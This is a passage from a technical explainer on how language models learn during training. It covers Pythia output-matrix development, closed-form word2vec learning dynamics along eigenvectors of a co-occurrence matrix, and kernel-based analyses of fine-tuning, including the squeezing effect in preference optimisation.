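He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that the output matrices of three Pythia models reorganised most strongly between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. During this period, the matrices' rows also began to reflect broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, a linear classifier could identify from the hidden vectors whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the output matrix favoured the correct verb.

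So in these models, some useful information appears in the hidden layers before the output weights can express it. "Output weights first" is therefore a poor description of how Pythia learns grammar. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the first movement from near-zero weights. The order also depends partly on the learning rates. When He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix, a higher rate made that matrix develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

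### Word vectors learned one direction at a time

A complete timetable is available for a simpler model of language. The word2vec algorithm gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximate its loss near zero weights and choose how much each pair of words counts. Training then amounts to making the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ match a table

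Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if words occurred independently. The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that does so three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never does.

If the vectors start very small, they first line up with the leading eigenvectors of M while their lengths hardly change, as in silent alignment. After that, each direction grows separately. If s is the variance of the word vectors along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then with a suitable unit of time

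ds/dt = s(λ − s)

This is the same logistic growth as in the two-layer linear network, here levelling off at s = λ. A direction that starts at a small value s₀ takes a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/s₀) to learn. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 4 and 1 and both start at s₀ = 0.0001. The first is half learned at t = 2.65, when the second has reached only 0.14% of its final value. Under a fixed kernel with the same eigenvalues, the second would be 16% learned when the first was half learned. Small initial weights therefore make the network learn the directions in distinct steps, with much less overlap than under a fixed kernel.

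The initial kernel cannot be used to predict the order and timing of learning, because it is close to zero when the vectors are very small. The eigenvalues of M, a matrix of data statistics, determine the order. Word frequency alone no longer determines it, because the chosen pair weights reduce the influence of common pairs. The original algorithm similarly skips many occurrences of common words.

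The researchers derived the result for random starting weights by discarding terms that become small, a step they have not yet made fully rigorous. But when they trained word vectors of length 200 on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model's learning curves closely followed the theory, even with random batches and the usual, larger initial weights. The original word2vec learned in a similar way, with some mixing between directions. In both models, the first three directions corresponded to people's names, government and geography.

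The final vectors were also similar. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Computing the leading eigenvectors of M directly, without training, gave 66.3%. The theory assumes that a word has the same vector whether it is the centre of a passage or part of the context, and it ignores word order, so it leaves out much of what a transformer learns. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a related model of next-token prediction in which concepts also emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

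### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on new examples. The one-step equation still applies, but the initial kernel is now that of the pretrained network. This kernel depends on what the model has already learned, so researchers cannot predict it from token counts in the new data and have to measure it.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of a step on x′ in terms of the model's log-probabilities on x:

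change in log p(x) = η A(x) K(x, x′) r′ + terms of order η²

Here r′ is the vector of residuals on x′, and K(x, x′) is a matrix with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A(x) subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit equally would not change the probabilities. For a response of many tokens, the effects of all its positions add up.

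They use this equation to propose an explanation for one kind of hallucination. If the kernel between two questions is large, training the model on the answer to one also makes it more likely to give that answer to the other, even when the answer is wrong there.

The equation also explains a side effect of training a model to avoid a response. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, the kernel is a multiple k of the identity matrix, and a training step pushes down the third token. The log-probabilities change by about 0.12ηk, −0.28ηk and −1.58ηk. The second token becomes less likely although the step didn't target it, and the most likely token becomes more likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why too much direct preference optimisation, which raises preferred responses and lowers rejected ones, can make even the preferred responses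 less likely.

Extending the equation from one step to a whole fine-tuning run requires the kernel to stay reasonably stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker condition, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. The experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* agree with the resulting predictions, but used models of only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* tested 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel could often describe fine-tuning when the task was phrased as a natural prompt. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not automatically stay close to the linearised model, but show that penalising distance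 from the pretrained weights can keep it there, as a similar penalty did for the classifiers trained from random weights.
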